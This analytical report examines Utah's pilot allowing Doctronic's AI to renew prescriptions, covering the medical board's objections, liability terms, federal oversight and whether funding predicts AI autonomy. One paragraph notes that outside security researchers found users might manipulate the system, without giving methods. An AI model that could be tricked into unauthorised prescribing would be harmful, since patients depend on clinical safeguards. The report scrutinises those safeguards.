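On April 20, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for years.

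The state refused the next day, because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. That reason holds for Phase One, but the board objected mainly to renewals without such a review, which begin in Phase Two. Boyd has since set up a joint working group with the board. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle replied that the company was following the process as designed, with safeguards in place and physicians involved, according to News From The States.

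National medical bodies raised similar concerns. The head of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions made without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

It is also unclear who would pay if a renewal harmed someone. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Yet the company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the policy office asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and exempt renewals from the cap. According to the state's slides, the terms have since changed. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor who advises the state, regards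 most of the drugs as low-risk but warns of "scope creep", in which approval of one use of AI quickly leads to much wider use.

Outside security researchers found that people might be able to manipulate the system. The office replied that the pilot's guardrails make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs. The second point is stronger because the first doesn't cover people trying to trick the system, who are not typical users.

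Doctronic's position is also uncertain because Utah can waive only its own rules, and the agreement leaves the company subject to federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic therefore depends partly on the FDA's decision not to intervene, which the agency could reverse more easily than a formal approval.

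### Did money or the waiver decide who came first?

Doctronic had not announced a mega-round when it signed the agreement. OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions from medical research, had raised far more money. Lauren reported in the newsletter *Hey Health Tech* that the company had raised $200 million at a valuation of $6 billion. Utah's slides list OpenEvidence and software that takes notes during appointments among the tools that already help clinicians. These tools generate answers or notes, and a clinician decides what to do with them.

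This comparison shows that a large investment in health AI can pay for a product that needs no authority. It doesn't show that OpenEvidence tried to get prescribing authority and failed, since a company that sells information to doctors may not want to sign prescriptions in their place.

Utah's waiver program explains much better why Doctronic came first. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company chose Utah partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox", a program for testing products under relaxed rules. According to the National Law Review, the state's AI policy office had already signed agreements with ElizaChat, which makes a mental-health app for teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions.

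Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) reports that a July 2025 study by the company also impressed the state. The study compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits and found that their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term prescriptions.

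The agreement requires a participant to have the financial resources to run its system responsibly, so funding mattered a little. Beyond that minimum, a larger funding round would not have given Doctronic legal permission, just as funding alone did not get self-driving companies their permits in California.

In October 2026 Utah added three more pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic-floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually work without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026), but for now doctors must review every case in the acne pilot (WBAP, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). The state widened the range of tasks before Doctronic was known to have completed Phase One, which gives some support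 to Mello's warning.

There is no public record of any state besides Utah approving AI renewals. Arizona, Delaware and Texas have sandbox programs, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), and Wyoming was preparing one in January. By June Doctronic was in talks with Arizona and Wyoming. A waiver law lets officials approve AI renewals, but they still have to be willing to do so.

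### Dates and verdict

The three dates for Doctronic are:

- **First large funding round:** none on public record.
- **Funding peak so far:** no mega-round on public record.
- **First routine consequential action without prior human approval:** none on public record. The state signed the agreement that would allow it in October 2025, but doctors were still approving every renewal in the latest published account.

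It is too early to score this case. If Doctronic reaches Phase Two without first raising a large round, the case will count as a miss for venture investment as a predictor. If Utah ends the pilot before Phase Two, the lack of a large round will have been a correct signal.
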